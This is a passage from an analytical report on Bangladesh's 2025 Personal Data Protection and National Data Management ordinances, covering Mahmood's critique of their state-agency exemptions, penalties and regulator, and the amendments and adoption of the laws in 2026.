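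The eight organisations issued their *Joint Statement on surveillance and interception in Bangladesh* (Amnesty International, 2026) more than five months after the new government took office. They asked for judicial approval of surveillance, controls on procurement and the release of a government review of past purchases, and noted "little public indication" of a broader review of the system. In Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, a letter from late November 2026, several organisations were still urging the government to "restore the safeguards that have been stripped away".

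## The dispute over the 2025 data protection laws

The interim government's cabinet, the Council of Advisers, approved the PDPO and the NDMO on 9 October 2025. The law ministry published both in the official gazette on 6 November, according to *Govt issues gazettes of 2 landmark ordinances on data protection, governance* (2025), a report by the state news agency BSS. Mahmood's article about them appeared on 19 October, so he was writing about an approved draft before the official text was published.

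### What the two laws do

The PDPO treats people as the owners of their personal data, and companies and ministries as its custodians. An organisation needs a person's consent to collect, store, transfer or use the data, unless an exception applies. People can ask an organisation to show them, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The law bans profiling, tracking and targeted advertising aimed at minors. It also covers companies abroad that handle Bangladeshis' data, including Meta and Google.

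The NDMO creates the regulator, the National Data Management Authority, and also puts it in charge of state data systems. These include a platform for exchanging data and a single digital identity that would link a person's national ID, passport and tax number. In *New data laws in Bangladesh*, a critique in The Daily Star, the lawyer Hossain warns that linked registers would let the state reconstruct where someone lives, travels, works and banks.

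In a February 2025 joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, TGI and five rights groups objected to an earlier draft of the PDPO. They warned that exemptions for police and intelligence agencies would override the rules on consent and on how much data the agencies could collect. They also wanted an independent regulator and an explanation of what had changed between drafts. The legal scholar Mohammad Ershadul Karim said in Prothom Alo's *Personal data protection ordinance* that the government described a draft as final in May, but that the version it approved in October was significantly different and left out key principles.

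Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the special assistant in charge of telecoms and information technology, said the government had consulted for six months. In DigiBanglaTech's *Data Discipline* (2025), he named the World Bank, Meta, Google and Uber among those it had met, but he did not name any rights groups.

### Mahmood's argument, section by section

In *New data laws put state power above people's privacy*, published in The Daily Star, Mahmood argued that the PDPO binds citizens and companies but leaves state agencies "answerable to no one but themselves". He thought the government had wasted a "politically cost-free win", because it could have learned from earlier drafts and from the laws of the European Union, Brazil, India, Singapore and Sri Lanka.

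His objections are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a foreign messaging company holds records of whom a student organiser in Dhaka has contacted, and an intelligence agency wants them. On Mahmood's reading, this is what the law would do:

1. Section 5 allows processing without consent when it is "necessary" for a legal obligation, the public interest or official authority. The company can therefore hand over the records without asking the student.
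2. Sections 19 and 26 require the company to preserve personal data and surrender it to regulatory agencies, without a warrant.
3. Section 29 lets the state designate data as "critical" or "confidential" and require companies to store it in Bangladesh. If contact records fall into such a category, the company cannot keep them out of reach on a foreign server, and agencies can also use their interception powers under section 97A of the Telecommunication Act.
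4. Section 24 exempts work on national security, public order and law enforcement, along with any other function the government adds later. The agency says that it was protecting public order.
5. Section 48 allows administrative action against officials who violate privacy. The student complains, but the agency's work was exempt, so there is no violation to punish.

Mahmood feared that such unchecked access could lead to arbitrary arrests, enforced disappearances and killings.

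### How his reading compares with the published law

Mahmood's argument depends most on section 24, and the published law largely supports him there. In *When Data Protection Fails to Protect*, Saha, Chan and Sultana (2026) made their own translation of the gazetted Bangla text and found exemptions for national security, public order, law enforcement, taxation and other administrative functions, and a power for the government to add more through subordinate rules. The law refers to necessity and proportionality, but does not require a judge's approval, a log of each access or notice to the person concerned.

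Hossain notes that the exemptions in section 24(1) are from the consent requirement, and that later subsections limit their blanket use. Mahmood therefore overstates the effect of section 24 when he writes that it effectively removes public institutions from legal scrutiny. An agency that does not need consent may still have other duties, such as keeping the data secure.

Section 5 is less alarming than Mahmood suggests. Mahbub and Jamil, who summarised the approved text for business clients, list several grounds for processing without consent, including contracts, legal claims and threats to life. They do not mention official authority, though their list is not meant to be complete. Even if the law contains the grounds Mahmood describes, the European Union's GDPR also allows processing for legal obligations and official tasks. The bigger difference is that the GDPR requires an independent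 regulator to check how public bodies use those grounds.

His argument is weakest on sections 19 and 26. Saha and colleagues cite section 19 among the provisions on compliance records and breach notices. Mahbub and Jamil describe a duty to keep records "related to personal data processing" for at least five years. Such records do not necessarily include the data itself. In the approved draft, section 26 let the Authority enter any premises or system that held personal data. This broad power belongs to the regulator, so the intelligence agency in the example would have to work through the Authority or rely on another law.

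Such laws already exist. Besides section 97A, the Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 let the authorities access traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, and when) if they had "reason to believe" that an offence might occur. Saha and colleagues conclude that state surveillance will continue mainly under laws like these. The best-supported criticism of the PDPO is therefore that it fails to restrain existing powers. There is less evidence for Mahmood's suggestion that it also creates new ones.

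Mahmood's terms for section 29 do not quite match the law, which sorts personal data into four classes (public, internal, confidential and restricted) and has no "critical" class. The law does define the top two classes, but the definitions are open-ended because the government can designate any other personal data as restricted. This supports his complaint about a "blank cheque".

The most disputed question was whether section 29 required local storage. The approved text said that confidential and restricted data must stay within Bangladesh's jurisdiction. Prothom Alo read this as implied localisation. In an open letter published as DigiBanglaTech's *Clarification and Further Engagement on PDPO and NDGO* (2025), Taiyeb replied that companies could process even restricted data abroad as long as they remained answerable to Bangladeshi courts. Both readings are plausible because "jurisdiction"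 can mean a place or a court's authority.

The government made the rule more explicit in a February 2026 amendment. Companies had to keep a synchronised, real-time copy in Bangladesh of cloud data that was restricted or came from critical information infrastructure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President implemented Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Ordinance, 2026*. This was narrower than a duty to store all data locally, but it was still a form of localisation and resembled the local-copy requirement that Mahmood had opposed in the 2021 draft.

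A further revision in March removed the localisation mandates, according to CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies. But if the Authority found a data breach that threatened the national interest or public security, the revised section 29 still let it order a company to move its data to another cloud, or stop using one, within 60 days. Mahmood's concern about official discretion therefore still applies, although the general storage duty he criticised is gone.

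Section 48 of the approved draft made a government employee involved in a violation liable to a fine and trial by a tribunal, under rules that the government would write. This clause is probably section 47 in the gazetted law, since two later provisions that Prothom Alo cited as sections 50 and 55 of the draft became sections 49 and 54.

Mahmood called this clause "symbolic at best", because the law shields the acts the clause is meant to punish. The objection is strong when an agency is doing exempt work, but weaker for ordinary corruption. Saha and colleagues cite reports that government employees illegally sold national ID records and phone call details through social media groups, which no security exemption would plausibly cover. The clause could help punish such sales, even if it does little about an agency that collects data under orders.

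### The penalties and the regulator

The approved law combined administrative fines, civil compensation and prison terms of up to seven years. Mahmood compared the longest terms to those for armed robbery or kidnapping, and told Prothom Alo that the maximum in Australia was one year. He also objected that the state faced no comparable penalty. This is true of state institutions, since the clause on officials punishes individual employees but not their ministry.

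However, he was wrong to say that company fines of 1 to 5 percent of turnover "far exceed regional and global standards". The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and Singapore allows up to 10 percent of local turnover for larger firms. He had named both the EU and Singapore as models. An objection to the minimum fine would be better. Mahbub and Jamil give a range of 1 to 2 percent for general violations and 2 to 5 percent for "significant" data holders. If the lower figures are binding, even a minor breach could cost a company 1 percent of its turnover.

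His criticism of the regulator is stronger. He wrote that the Authority and the board that sets its policy consist entirely of officials and government appointees. The published NDMO supports this. The prime minister chairs the board, and most of its members are ministers and senior officials. The government nominates the board's one civil society member and can remove that person early, as Saha and colleagues found. Under the PDPO, the government can also give the Authority binding directions on grounds such as security and public order.

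The Authority is attached to the Prime Minister's Office. Hossain points out that it would design and run the state's data systems and also enforce the rules on them. It might readily fine a bank that mishandled customer records, but would have much less freedom to act against a ministry, particularly over a project the prime minister supported.

### The case for the laws

Taiyeb presented the PDPO as a response to the abuses that worried Mahmood, saying that people had used personal data to carry out enforced disappearances and murders, and that location tracking had led to arrests. In DigiBanglaTech, he described the Authority as quasi-judicial, meaning that it would rule on disputes somewhat like a court, and said it had only the powers its duties required. Such a body could spare people with a complaint against a company a long and expensive lawsuit. But a court-like procedure does not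 make a regulator independent if the government chooses its members and can direct it.

In an open letter dated 24 October, Taiyeb said a recent Daily Star article had relied on an outdated draft. He did not name the article, and the newspaper had published at least two critical ones that week, including Mahmood's. Taiyeb denied that the law required companies to store all data in Bangladesh or mandated a penalty of 5 percent of turnover. Mahmood had written about data that the state chose to designate and about a range of fines, and had made neither of the claims Taiyeb denied. Taiyeb did not address the exemptions for state agencies, which were Mahmood's main objection.

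Greenleaf and Al Razi give the PDPO a more favourable legal assessment, counting it among the interim government's achievements and calling it "a major step towards modern data privacy". This is compatible with much of Mahmood's criticism, since enforceable rights against companies would benefit people even if they had little protection from the state. Mahmood accepted that the framework was "not without merit" and followed international practice in places, though he attributed the similarities to copying.

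### Business objections and the amendments

Companies criticized the same laws for different reasons. In *New data regulations warrant urgent rethinking*, Ahmed (2025), the chief executive of the ride-hailing and delivery company Pathao, argued that local storage requirements and heavy penalties would isolate Bangladesh from the global digital economy, and warned that global platforms might leave. Ahmed estimated that online sellers who depend on social media generate $1.5 billion in transactions a year and include at least 200,000 young entrepreneurs.

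Ahmed and Mahmood both mentioned surveillance and disliked the penalties, but they disagreed about the effect of applying the law to foreign companies. Ahmed thought it would burden companies with conflicting legal duties, while Mahmood thought companies would use those conflicts as an excuse to avoid accountability.

The January 2026 amendments met much of the business case but did not address Mahmood's main objection. The government removed the broad localisation requirements and scrapped jail terms for violations by technology firms (The Daily Star, 2026). When CCIA asked for more changes that April, it concentrated on cloud orders, data transfers, fees on profits from data and the personal liability of company officials. It wanted a judge to review any order to move a company's data, but did not ask for the same protection when an agency seeks a citizen's records.

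Civil society groups stayed closer to Mahmood's position. EU SEE's *Government introduces two data protection and governance laws* reports that Transparency International Bangladesh criticised the broad exemptions and warned that, without judicial oversight, the PDPO could become a tool of state control. Transparency International Bangladesh's director, Iftekharuzzaman, repeated the warning after the 2026 election, saying in The New Nation's *New digital law fuels civil liberty concern* (2026) that the PDPO, the NDMO and the telecom amendments all concentrated "excessive power in government hands".

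### What the elected parliament did

Parliament passed the National Data Management Bill on 10 April 2026 by voice vote, without discussion, according to BSS's *JS passes 20 bills* (2026). That report, which covers only the sittings up to the afternoon prayer break, does not list a personal data bill. But Taiyeb, by then out of office, said in DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026) that parliament had adopted both ordinances. ConsentStack's *Personal Data Protection Act, 2026*, a compliance guide, dates that Act to 10 April. Both laws now appear to have a permanent basis.

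Taiyeb said the new government had dropped the criminal provisions for large-scale privacy violations, and he blamed pressure from platforms for the change. He also said citizens could take the government to court over their data. None of the reported changes narrowed the exemptions for state agencies or made the Authority independent.

People may also have to wait before they can fully use their new rights. According to Greenleaf and Al Razi, the PDPO took effect immediately except for its rules on chief data officers, complaints and offences. The government had promised organisations 18 months to prepare, but it is unclear whether the Act kept this delay. In April 2026 the government had not yet set up the Authority.

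In July, IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026) described another breach, in which 250 taka could buy access to an online folder of data sorted by constituency. Nobody knew who was legally accountable for it. Analysts cited in the report said the enforcement body lacked the independence to hold powerful public or private actors to account, much as Mahmood had argued nine months earlier. He is not known to have commented publicly on the two laws since parliament adopted them, and TGI's known joint statements from that period concern surveillance and interception.
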